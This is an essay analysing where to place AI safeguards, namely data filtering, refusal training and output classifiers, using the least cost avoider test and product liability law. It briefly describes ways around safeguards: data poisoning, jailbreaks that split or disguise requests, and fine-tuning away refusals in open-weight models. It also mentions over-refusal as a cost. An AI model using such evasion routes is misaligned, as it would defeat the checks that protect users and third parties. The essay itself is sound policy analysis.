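# Where to Prevent Harm in an AI System: Training Data, Fine-Tuning or Output Classifiers, Judged by the Least Cost Avoider Test

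## The three places to intervene and who controls them

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. People use these models to draft letters, write software and look up medical questions, but the models can also contribute to harm, such as by giving a wrong dose, writing a convincing fraudulent email or explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. There are three places to intervene. The organisation that trains the model can remove material from the training data, the text the model learns from, so that the model never learns it. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. Finally, whoever runs the model can add an output classifier, a separate detector that checks each exchange, to block harmful ones.

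The least cost avoider test, which comes from the economics of accident law, assigns responsibility to the party that could have prevented a harm at the lowest total cost. Applying it to AI requires some knowledge of how a model is built and who can change it at each stage.

### From raw text to an answer

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b can serve as the example throughout, because OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, documented most of the steps. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this model and a smaller one. gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes.

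OpenAI first assembled trillions of tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), focused on science, programming and general knowledge. It then filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, reusing filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. This step, called training-data filtering, affects what the model knows.

The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns the patterns in all that text. For gpt-oss-120b this took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years' work for a single chip. Leading models need far more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 independent experts, pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a "base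 model", which has broad abilities but no particular tendency to use them safely.

In fine-tuning, the developer shapes how the model behaves by showing it examples of good answers, or by having people or another AI system grade its answers and then adjusting the weights to make high-graded answers more likely. This stage takes much less computing than pretraining, though often a great deal of human labour. OpenAI used it to teach gpt-oss-120b to reason through problems, use tools and refuse a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice. Teaching a model to refuse, known as refusal training, changes how it tends to behave but leaves most of its underlying knowledge in place.

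On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the finished weights. Suppose a small company builds a study aid for biology students on top of the model, and a user asks the study aid how to make a virus spread more easily. Besides the model, the product has a chat window, perhaps a search tool, and possibly a classifier, which can inspect the question before the model receives it or the answer before it appears on the screen. A classifier affects what reaches the user, but it doesn't change the model's knowledge or how the model tends to respond.

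So a user asking the same question can fail to get the method in three ways. If the data filter worked, the model never learned the method and gives a vague or wrong answer. If the refusal training worked, the model may have learned the method but refuses to give it. If only the classifier worked, the model has written out the whole method, but the user sees an error message.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced models, divides protective measures into nearly the same three categories: limiting what a model can do, shaping how it responds, and detecting and intervening during use. It adds two more, controls on who gets access and help for outside defenders. The categories sometimes overlap. "Unlearning", for instance, is extra training after pretraining that tries to suppress a particular piece of knowledge, so it happens at the fine-tuning stage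 but has the same target as a data filter. Similarly, OpenAI trained its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra with an adjustable refusal boundary, which becomes more conservative for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This behavior is trained in, but it depends on information that exists only once people are using the model.

### Who can operate each one

Five kinds of party appear along this path. Data suppliers (web-scraping projects, publishers, and firms that pay people to write or label examples) provide the text. The developer trains the general model. The deployer offers it to users in a product. A later modifier changes an existing model, usually by fine-tuning. The user asks the questions. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a longer chain that also includes chip makers, cloud computing companies and platforms. These matter for some kinds of regulation,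 but in those roles they don't operate any of the three measures.

| Party | Training-data filtering | Fine-tuning for safety | Output classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data supplier | Can clean or withhold its own material | Can supply examples, but does not train | No |
| Developer | Yes | Yes, until it gives up control of the weights | Yes, if it also hosts the model |
| Deployer | No | Only with the weights, or if the host sells fine-tuning | Yes, around its own product |
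| Later modifier | No, though it can train missing material back in | Yes, and it can also undo earlier training | Yes, if it runs the model |
| User of a hosted model | No | Only if the host sells fine-tuning | No |

Data suppliers have limited control over what a developer trains on. A supplier can refuse to sell a collection of dangerous laboratory protocols, but Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a developer facing strict rules on suppliers could turn to offshore brokers or scrape the material elsewhere. Suppliers can also do damage without the developer's knowledge. In *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collect research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in public sources such as Wikipedia pages so that models will train on it. In some of that work, poisoning as little as 0.1% of the data had effects that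 survived later fine-tuning. Only the developer sees the whole collection, mostly through automated tools.

A deployer has no practical way to filter the pretraining data of somebody else's model. The model was trained on that data months earlier, and removing any of it would mean paying for pretraining again. But a deployer can run a classifier, and it doesn't have to build one. OpenAI offers a downloadable classifier called gpt-oss-safeguard, which a deployer can run with its own written policy about what to flag. The deployer then decides whether and how to act on the results.

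Modifiers are the hardest group to place. Some want to remove a model's safeguards, but most just want a better legal assistant or a model that handles Yoruba. Even they can weaken the safeguards, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes refusal training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain that under EU rules a modifier becomes a model's "provider", with the duties that involves, once its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Responsibility for smaller changes remains unclear. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, write that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies a released model for harmful purposes.

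These are roles, and one firm can fill several. OpenAI controls all three places for GPT-6 Astra because it trains the model, fine-tunes it and runs it for the public. Its summary of the model's training content lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text from public sources, partnerships, synthetic data and human writers, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Its account of preparing the model for release describes a stack of trained refusals, safety classifiers and offline detection of abuse. With gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI filtered the data and trained the refusals but left the rest to others. It called the model's document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems.

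### Hosted and open-weight models

That difference comes from how the model is released. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests). Because every question and answer passes through those computers, the provider can screen them with a classifier that customers can't switch off, tighten it overnight after discovering a new way around it, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to evade it.

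An open-weight model is a file that anyone who downloads it can run without telling anyone. The file for gpt-oss-120b takes up about 61 gibibytes, and the model runs on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes. If the developer publishes a classifier with the model, the classifier is a separate program that the downloader can choose not to run. This takes no skill, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable. Tse and colleagues agree, but still see some use in releasing these safeguards because they prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated abusers, and give honest deployers a starting point.

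The effects of data filtering and refusal training remain in any copy of the model file because they are in the weights. The two differ greatly in tamper resistance, with filtering generally the more resistant. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard by altering the model.

Most people don't know how to retrain a model, but that is only slightly reassuring. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four tiers, from ordinary users up to organisations with resources like a developer's own. They observe that the tiers interact, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for ordinary users to download. The largest models are a partial exception, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

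A developer can release the weights of a closed model at any time, but it can't recall copies that people have already made. If it finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version and hope that others switch. Some developers therefore release models in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated Z.AI's GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered wider access through an API before publishing the weights in 2026.

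Hosting does not fully protect a model's safeguards. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API, and those customers can sometimes train the safeguards away without seeing the weights, though the provider can at least inspect the training examples they submit. Open release can still be justified, because open weights let hospitals keep patient data on their own premises, let outside researchers check a developer's claims, and let people adapt models to languages that the big companies neglect. If preventing harm means keeping the weights closed, the loss of these benefits is part of the cost of prevention.

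The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent tests, and the Singapore Consensus puts the gap at several months. A provider that blocks a dangerous answer in its hosted model may therefore only be delaying access to it, unless the developers of open-weight models address the same danger before release.

### False positives and false negatives

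A smoke alarm can go off when someone burns toast (a false positive) or stay silent while a sofa smoulders (a false negative). Making a given sensor more sensitive catches more fires but also causes more false alarms. A better sensor can reduce both errors.

All three measures can block harmless or useful material. A data filter meant to catch weapons research may throw out papers that would have helped with vaccines. A model with heavy refusal training may decline ordinary medical questions, which developers call over-refusal. A classifier may block a novelist's murder scene. The novelist can see that the answer was blocked and complain, but nobody using a model trained on filtered data can tell which missing paper made its answer worse.

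When dangerous questions are rare, a classifier that seems accurate can still block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a service receives a million questions a day, of which 100 are dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 95 dangerous questions, misses 5, and blocks 9,999 harmless ones, so more than 99% of the questions it blocks are harmless. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the 95 would have led to and how being blocked affects the people who asked the other 9,999.

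### Four questions for each place

We compare the three places by asking whether anyone can detect the harm there, how easily someone can evade the measure, what it costs, and who can act most cheaply.

Detecting harm depends largely on what information is available at each stage. Someone filtering training data can read a document but can't know who will eventually ask about it. The danger may not even be in any single document. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model can combine harmless general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques and become able to help with a harmful synthesis. A classifier can check the actual question and answer, and sometimes the user's earlier conversations. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest a general rule of thumb that measures far upstream are blunter, while measures close to the user can be more precise. Their example is detailed knowledge of virology,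 which could speed up work on a bioweapon or a vaccine depending on who has it and why. However, this precision requires somebody to monitor what people are doing.

Attackers have two main ways to evade safeguards, and these threaten different measures. They can disguise a request or split it into innocent-looking pieces (a "jailbreak"), which can defeat both trained refusals and classifiers. They can also change the model itself, which requires the weights or a fine-tuning service. A third method, aimed at data filtering in particular, is to give the model the missing document along with the question.

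The cost of an intervention includes the computing bill, the delay that a check adds to each answer, and the value of legitimate uses lost to false positives. A developer pays for filtering once per training run, however many people later use the model, while a classifier adds cost to every exchange it checks. But correcting a bad classifier means adjusting or retraining a fairly small program, whereas correcting a bad data filter can mean pretraining the model again.

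People disagree most about who can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning or a check, the platform that spread the content could have labelled it, and the user could have asked a doctor. Reasonable people will rank the costs of these precautions differently. The ranking can also change when a developer releases a model's weights. Until OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it could alter every copy. Afterwards it could not alter the copies other people held, and the people who had downloaded them could take the cheapest remaining precautions.

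## What the least cost avoider test asks

The least cost avoider test grew out of an argument that, in ideal conditions, it makes no difference whom the law holds responsible for a harm. The economist Ronald Coase made that argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), using a series of disputes between neighbours, including one between a railway whose steam engines throw sparks and the farmers whose crops catch fire.

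### Sparks, crops and bargaining

In Coase's figures, one train a day earns the railway $150 a year and costs $50 to run. Two trains earn $250 and cost $100. Each train also burns $60 worth of crops a year. The second train therefore adds $100 of transport at a cost of $110 ($50 to run it and $60 in crops), so it would be better not to run it.

If the railway has to pay for burnt crops, it won't run the second train, because it would earn $50 after running costs and then owe the farmers $60. If the railway owes the farmers nothing, it would like to run the train. But the farmers would lose $60 and the railway would gain only $50, so they can offer it, say, $55 to cancel the train, and both sides are better off. One train runs in either case, and the law determines only who pays whom.

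Economists call this result the Coase theorem. In Medema's (2020) careful version, rational people who can bargain at no cost will reach an efficient outcome however the law first distributes rights. The outcome may still depend on who starts with the rights, because a right is worth money and its holder can afford to pay more for other things.

Coase believed that bargaining is costly in practice. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. A railway might manage this with a dozen farmers, but someone who loses her savings to a fraudster who wrote his emails with a chatbot could hardly have paid the chatbot's developer to train it differently. Before the fraud, she didn't know that she would be the victim or which model he would use.

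When bargaining costs too much, the legal rule does affect what people do, and making the railway pay for burnt crops can lower total production. A farmer who gets the market price for burnt crops doesn't mind if they burn, so he plants right up to the track. Suppose this doubles the damage, to $120 for one train. The railway would then lose $20 a year running a single train ($150 less $50 less $120), so it would close. If it owed nothing, it would run both trains, and the farmers would leave the land by the track unplanted. They would give up $160 of crops there, but their labour and materials would produce $150 of something else. Coase calculates that total production is $20 higher with both trains running than with no railway, even though the second train is wasteful.

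So the farmers had their own precaution, which cost only $10, but full compensation removed their reason to use it. With other figures, it would be better to make the railway pay. Coase's point was that somebody has to compare the whole result under each rule.

A single firm can avoid costly bargaining by controlling both sides of the problem, as when a landowner decides how to use two neighbouring fields. A company that controls all three measures can move money from data filtering to a classifier without negotiating with anyone, though it still needs a reason to care about people outside the company whom the model might harm. A deployer that rents somebody else's model has to bargain for any change to the model's training.

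### Putting the cost on the cheapest avoider

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, dealt with the cases where bargaining fails. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. This means tolerating some accidents, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause. "Cost" here covers more than money. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), Calabresi and Melamed count the loss of a leg as a cost, though they concede that putting a price on it would seem callous.

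When people can't bargain, putting the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply usually keeps the sum low. Calabresi defined this party with a thought experiment in which the loss lands on an arbitrary person, who can then pay anyone else to behave differently. The cheapest cost avoider is the party this person would find it most worthwhile to pay.

Sometimes nobody knows who the least cost avoider is. Calabresi and Melamed would then put the cost on the party that can most easily get the right party to act if the choice turns out to be wrong. In AI, that will often be the deployer. It has a contract with the developer, so if a court charges it for a harm that the developer could have prevented more cheaply, it can demand a safer model or a lower price. A user who clicked "accept" on standard terms has no such leverage.

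The law can apply the test by imposing a duty, such as requiring every company that hosts a model to run a classifier, or by making the company pay for the harm and letting it choose its own precautions. Calabresi and Melamed object to direct commands mainly because whoever issues them has to know the benefits of an activity as well as its costs, and this information is difficult and expensive to get. They still expect commands to work better in some situations.

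Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. The court doesn't have to make the comparison itself. The party needs the ability to act as well as knowledge, since an outside researcher may understand a model's weaknesses better than the company renting it and still have no way to change anything. If one party knows more and another can do more, the court has to weigh those advantages against each other.

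A precaution's cost must also be weighed against the number of accidents it prevents. In Calabresi and Hirschoff's example, a $100 safety device that would prevent ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident. Similarly, a one-off expense such as data filtering may be far larger than the loss from a single fraud or poisoning, but small for each harm it prevents.

### Negligence, strict liability and blame

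Courts more often ask whether somebody was negligent. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand decided a case about a barge that had broken loose from its pier and damaged other boats. He reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of the accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under what lawyers now call the Hand formula, a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution for which

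B < P × L

If a $200 mooring line would remove a 1% chance of $50,000 in damage, the owner should buy it because the expected loss without it is $500.

The formula tests one party's precaution at a time, so several parties can fail it over the same accident. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a $100 accident that the injurer could prevent for $5 and the victim for $50, so either precaution is worth taking. Under the traditional rule of contributory negligence, a careless victim recovers nothing. An injurer who knows this can skip the $5 precaution, expecting the victim either to spend the $50 or to lose in court. The victim then prevents the accident for $45 more than it would have cost the injurer. The least cost avoider test would put the loss on the injurer.

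To apply the Hand formula, a judge or jury has to estimate the costs of the accident and of the precaution. The least cost avoider test instead requires them to work out which side was better informed and had more alternatives, which Calabresi and Hirschoff thought would usually be easier.

Strict liability means a party pays for a harm however careful it was. This removes the argument about whether a precaution was worthwhile, but leaves open who should be strictly liable, and for which accidents. No court makes a manufacturer pay for every injury that involves its product. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed using the cheapest avoider test to decide who is liable, and the result can favour the business. A baseball fan who chooses a seat with no protective screen may be the best judge of whether the view is worth the risk of a stray ball. If so, he bears the loss, even if someone else was negligent.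 Whether a product was defective is a separate question, which product liability law handles with its own categories.

The least cost avoider need not have done anything wrong. If a great violinist takes a job in a foundry and crushes his hand, workers' compensation pays him roughly what it would pay any foundry worker. Calabresi and Hirschoff find this reasonable, because he knew better than his employer what the hand was worth. Conversely, a worker may use a machine carelessly and the employer may still be the least cost avoider, because it knows that workers are sometimes careless and can buy a machine that is harder to misuse.

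By the same reasoning, a company that hosts a model may have a duty to guard against fraudsters, even though they are far more to blame. A fraudster could avoid the harm at no cost by not committing the fraud, but making him responsible achieves little if nobody can find him or he has no money.

### A worked example

The figures below are hypothetical. Suppose a model with no safeguards would cause expected harm of 1,000, in any unit of money, and its developer can choose one measure to reduce it. Combinations of measures need a separate calculation. The cost of each measure includes the value of the legitimate uses it blocks. Each measure's total is its cost plus the harm it fails to prevent.

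| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented, hosted | Total, hosted | Harm prevented, open weights | Total, open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0% | 1,000 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Training-data filtering | 120 | 50% | 620 | 45% | 670 |
| Refusal training | 40 | 40% | 640 | 10% | 940 |
| Output classifier | 100 | 70% | 400 | 0% | 1,100 |

When the developer hosts the model, the classifier is the best choice because it has the lowest total, 400: it costs 100 and leaves 300 of harm. Refusal training costs 60 less but leaves 600 of harm, so its total is higher, even though it is the cheapest option and prevents the most harm per unit spent (10, against 7 for the classifier).

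Releasing the weights changes the ranking. The classifier prevents nothing when it is left off, and its total is then higher than with no safeguard. Refusal training loses most of its effect and the filter loses only a little, so filtering now has the lowest total, at 670.

The lowest total is 270 higher with open weights than with hosting. If the figures were real, this difference would be the safety cost of releasing the weights, to be weighed against benefits such as privacy and independent research.

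When a measure prevents only part of the harm, a court applying the Hand formula should compare the measure's burden with the harm it prevents. Filtering has a burden of 120 and prevents 500 in harm when the developer hosts the model, or 450 when it releases the weights. Filtering passes easily in both cases, but it is the cheapest choice only with open weights. A court could therefore find the developer of a hosted model negligent for using no safeguards and cite the missing filter as proof. If the court then ordered the developer to filter, the total cost would fall from 1,000 to 620, whereas a classifier would have reduced it to 400.

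If the law instead makes the developer pay for whatever harm remains, the developer's own costs are the totals in the table. A developer that expects to pay in full will choose the classifier for a hosted model and the filter for an open-weight one, even if the court doesn't know any of the figures.

### False medical advice

In the table, one company makes every choice. Curl and Rozenshtein's case of false medical advice is harder because the choice is among the developer, the deployer, a platform and the user. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot on another company's model. A mother asks it how much fever medicine to give her two-year-old, and it replies with an adult dose. She gives the child that dose, then posts the answer in a parents' group on a social network, where another parent follows it.

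The mother could not tell from the answer that it was wrong, so to be safe, she and everyone else would have had to check every answer, for example by phoning a pharmacist. One call takes little effort, but if 100,000 parents each spend ten minutes checking a dose, they spend nearly 17,000 hours in total.

A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help users much. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. A warning gives users very little to act on, because they can't tell whether they are the one in a million. If the manufacturer also supplies a test that identifies the people at risk, users may become the best judges, provided they have a good substitute. Someone at risk from a cosmetic can buy another brand. Someone who needs a drug to stay alive can't usefully act on the warning, but the manufacturer can at least look for a safer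 drug.

For the pharmacy's chatbot, the equivalent of the test would be to show the official dose table for the child's age next to the answer, so the mother could spot the mistake in seconds. If only a doctor could answer the question and she can't reach one, responsibility moves back towards the companies.

If a developer's terms of use forbid medical questions, a lawnmower example from Calabresi and Hirschoff applies. The mower's manufacturer may warn users not to mow near rocks, but it knows that people will, so the warning shouldn't protect it when a stone hits a passer-by. Somebody who drives the mower along the pavement is doing something much stranger, and can judge the danger better than the manufacturer can. Asking a chatbot about a child's fever is like mowing near rocks, while wiring a general chatbot to a hospital drug pump, against the developer's instructions, is more like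 driving on the pavement.

The platform is badly placed to prevent the harm because it sees a post about a dose without knowing the child's age or weight, and may not know that a chatbot supplied the figure. It would have to check an enormous number of posts to catch this one. Curl and Rozenshtein also point out that "false" and "misleading" are hard to define consistently, although a wrong dose is easier to identify than most falsehoods.

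That leaves the developer and the pharmacy. The developer could train the model to be more careful about doses, which would benefit every product that uses the model. But the training would affect nurses and pharmacology students as well as parents, and Curl and Rozenshtein warn that heavy restrictions can make models avoid sensitive subjects altogether. The pharmacy knows that its users are customers, sells a limited range of medicines and already has the correct doses on file. It can check any dose in an answer against those records before the customer sees it. On these facts, the pharmacy looks like the least cost avoider.

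The result depends heavily on the facts. If the mother had used the developer's own chatbot, the developer would also have been the deployer and responsible for both precautions. If she had run an open-weight model on her laptop, there would have been no deployer, and the choice would have been between what the developer could do before release and what she could do herself.

Price and Cohen (2024), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, reach a similar answer for hospitals. The performance of medical AI varies substantially from place to place, and they argue that existing legal doctrines give nobody a good incentive to deal with this. They would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within the hospital system, but if a hospital can't get the information it needs to adapt and monitor the AI, they would shift liability to the developers who are keeping that information secret.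 This follows the logic of Calabresi and Hirschoff's question, since a hospital that can't see how a system performs can't compare costs. Shifting liability would also give developers a reason to share what they know.

Courts need information too. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, focuses on what a case's records can prove. If they separate the AI's errors from the patient's failure to follow advice and from the natural course of the disease, strong liability for the AI's errors works as intended in accident law. If the records are too coarse to separate these causes, a payment that gives the developer a reason to be careful also insures patients against their own carelessness. Developers can design the records as well as the advice. A pharmacy chatbot that saves the child's age with each answer makes it much easier to tell whether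 the chatbot gave the wrong dose or the parent misread the right one.

### Unknown costs

The test assumes that somebody can estimate the costs, which the economist Mario Rizzo thought was an illusion. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarizes his argument that courts can't identify the cheaper avoider because technology changes too unpredictably and social cost has no objective measure. He would have courts hold defendants liable for the damage they cause, whether or not they acted reasonably. His objection seems especially strong for AI, where a safeguard that works now may fail within a few months.

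One reply is that the test requires only a ranking, which can stay correct even when the estimates are far off. In the worked example, the classifier is the best choice for a hosted model whenever the expected harm is above 200, so the choice is the same at 1,000 as at 1,000,000. With open weights, filtering is best whenever the expected harm is above about 267. The ranking is more sensitive to how well each measure works. If the hosted classifier prevented less than 48% of the harm, filtering would rank above it. Evidence about effectiveness, which people can collect by testing, is therefore more useful than a precise forecast of the harm.

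The other reply is that making a party pay gives it a reason to find out. Calabresi and Hirschoff say this about the manufacturer of a dangerous drug that has no substitute. The manufacturer may have no way to make the drug safer today, but it can weigh the cost of more research against the injuries, and patients can't. This reply seems fairly strong for large developers, which can run experiments on their own models. It is weaker for a harm that nobody has thought of, because no party is in a good position to weigh the cost of research against it.

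Rizzo's alternative, holding people liable for the harm they cause, is also difficult because a court has to decide who caused the harm.

### Describing the harm

Coase discusses an English case from the 1870s in which a man's chimneys began to smoke after his neighbours rebuilt their house with a higher wall and put timber on its roof. The appeal judges decided that he had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires. Coase argued that both sides had caused it, because there would have been no smoke in the house without both the wall and the fires.

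The case of the poisoned child raises the same problem. The model produced a wrong dose, the pharmacy gave customers a tool without checking its answers, and the mother gave her child medicine without reading the leaflet. All three descriptions are true, but each points to a different party. The answer also depends on how broadly the harm is described. If it is "chatbots making mistakes about medicine", the developer looks like the least cost avoider, because it can improve many products at once. If it is "pharmacy chatbots giving wrong doses for children", the pharmacy looks like the least cost avoider.

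It helps to describe the harm as the injury itself, such as a child receiving too much medicine, and then list the precautions each party could take against it. This keeps every party's conduct out of the description of the harm. The approach is close to Coase's advice to compare the total results of different arrangements.

Calabresi and Hirschoff treat the breadth of a rule as a practical matter, because a broad rule costs little to apply but gives the wrong answer in unusual cases. Courts in many places hold companies that use explosives liable with almost no exceptions, because victims who could have judged the risk better are too rare to be worth looking for. With ordinary products, courts let the manufacturer argue that a particular user was better placed to judge the risk. The same approach could work for AI, with broad rules for harms where one party is nearly always better placed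 and case-by-case decisions for harms like bad medical advice. But someone still has to choose the categories, and that choice can decide who pays in a close case.

### Fairness

Many people think accident law should focus on what the injurer owes the victim. Calabresi (2014), in *A Broader View of the Cathedral*, describes a revival of this view among legal scholars. Some stress the victim's right to compensation, and others stress the right to get back at the person responsible. On this view, a company that misled a mother about her child's medicine owes her something, even if she could have prevented the harm at lower cost.

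Another problem is that if the value of a precaution depends on what people would pay for it, the safety of poor people will count for less. Calabresi and Melamed acknowledge that the efficient outcome depends on how wealth is distributed. They list distribution and other considerations of justice as reasons for giving people rights, separate from efficiency. A legislature can therefore use the test to see what a rule would cost and still choose a more expensive rule because it is fairer.

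The choice between negligence and strict liability can often be based on fairness without adding to the total cost. In the worked example, 300 of harm remains after the developer of a hosted model installs the classifier. Under a negligence rule that requires the classifier, the developer has done its duty and the victims bear the 300. Under strict liability, the developer pays it. The developer installs the classifier under both rules. But compensation may change how the victims behave, as it did when the farmers planted beside the track. That is a serious concern for a business that can insure its losses and stop checking a chatbot's answers. It is much less of a concern for a parent, who has every reason to get a child's dose right whatever a court might award.

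## What counts as a defect in an AI model

A manufacturer can owe damages for an injury without proof that it was careless, but only if its product was defective. American courts recognise three kinds of defect. The usual definitions come from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Restatement isn't binding, but judges often follow it.

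A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the manufacturer was. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. If a car's fuel tank sits where any rear collision will rupture it, every car of that model has the flaw. A product is defective because of inadequate warnings if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced the risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without them.

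Liability is truly strict only for manufacturing defects. For design and warning defects, a court decides what would have been reasonable by weighing costs against benefits, much as in the Hand formula. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on how the defect is classified.

### Two tests for a bad design

Under the older consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test works well for exploding bottles, and it also works for some chatbot cases, since no parent expects a homework helper to encourage a child's suicidal thoughts. But consumers have no settled expectation about how often a classifier should miss a question about viruses.

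The consumer expectations test also handles bystanders badly. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a suit against a company whose fertiliser a bomber had turned into a weapon. The court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. By that reasoning, a model that helps a terrorist is not defective under this test if it works as he expected.

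Most courts now use some form of risk-utility test, which weighs a design's benefits against its risks. California's standard jury instruction lists five factors: how serious the harm could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, what that design would have cost, and what its disadvantages would have been. Once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The Restatement puts more of the burden on plaintiffs, who must identify a reasonable alternative design. Sharkey notes that few courts have adopted this requirement.

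The burden of proof matters a great deal for AI. To prove directly that a leading model would have been just as useful with more of its training data removed, a plaintiff would have to pretrain a second model, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In practice she would have to point to a rival's model or to experiments on smaller models, whereas the developer has the data and can run the experiments.

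Neither test identifies the least cost avoider. A court looks at one product and decides whether it should have been safer, without ranking everyone who could have prevented the harm. In the pharmacy chatbot example, where a child was given an adult dose, the pharmacy could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. The underlying model could still be defective if the developer could have made it safer at a reasonable cost. The court might then hold both companies liable and divide the damages between them.

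### When a data filter misses something

Suppose a developer tries to remove every document about making viruses more transmissible from its training data, but its filter misses 40 of them, and the model later helps someone who is trying to do this. The victims' lawyer would want to call this a manufacturing defect, arguing that the model departs from its design because it was trained on documents the developer meant to exclude. On that argument, the developer's care is irrelevant.

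This argument has two problems. Every copy of the model contains the same weights, so there is no correctly made copy to compare the defective one with. The developer also chose how sensitive to make the filter. A stricter setting would have caught more of the 40 documents but also removed more vaccine research, so the developer accepted some misses. The leak therefore seems to raise a question of design, namely whether a better filter or a stricter setting would have been worth the added expense or lost research.

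The answer changes if a software crash let one folder of data skip the filter. The developer then failed to follow its own specification, and the whole production run came out wrong, as when a factory uses the wrong steel for a month. This looks much more like a manufacturing defect. So does a damaged copy of the weights on one server, or a server that runs last month's version of a classifier.

Occasional wrong answers are harder to classify as manufacturing or design defects. A model might give the right dose 9,999 times and the wrong one once, which resembles a manufacturing defect such as one cracked bottle in a batch. But unlike a bottle maker, who doesn't plan for cracks, developers usually have a model choose its words partly at random, and they can measure the error rate before release. If they could also have reduced that rate, the error is closer to a design defect.

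Ramakrishnan raises the deeper difficulty that developers don't design a model's weights in the ordinary sense, because pretraining finds them through an automated search. A system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, is plainly a design choice, and a plaintiff can object to one that tells the model to please the user. But if the model has a hidden tendency that nobody chose, the real complaint may be that the company tested it too little, and asking jurors about "an alternative design" could confuse them.

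### A missing classifier

A missing classifier fits the design-defect category more easily, much like a missing guard on a saw. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) describes a comparable ruling in the federal litigation over social media addiction, where the judge let design-defect claims based on missing parental and screen-time controls proceed.

The plaintiff would still have to address false positives. In the earlier example of a service with a million questions a day, the classifier blocked 95 dangerous questions and 9,999 harmless ones. Under California's instruction, blocking the harmless questions is a disadvantage of the alternative design. Jurors would probably accept that disadvantage if the 95 dangerous questions were about biological weapons, but might not if they were about picking locks.

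Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the output classifier. A plaintiff injured by deliberate misuse of such a model would therefore do better to propose data filtering as the alternative design.

Even for a hosted model, whether product liability applies may depend on how the company has arranged its safety checks. A classifier that blocks answers before they reach the user is part of the product. Ramakrishnan imagines a separate monitoring model that reviews all of a company's traffic but never interacts with the models that customers use. A court might see this monitor as an internal tool that the company never sold, which would put its failures outside product liability. If employees are supposed to review suspicious conversations and miss one, there is no defective product. A developer could therefore reduce its exposure to product liability by moving its checks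 out of the product, without making anyone safer.

### What a warning can do

Under the Restatement's commentary, a company that can reasonably design a danger out must do so, rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer a warning to redesigning a model, because putting one on the screen costs almost nothing.

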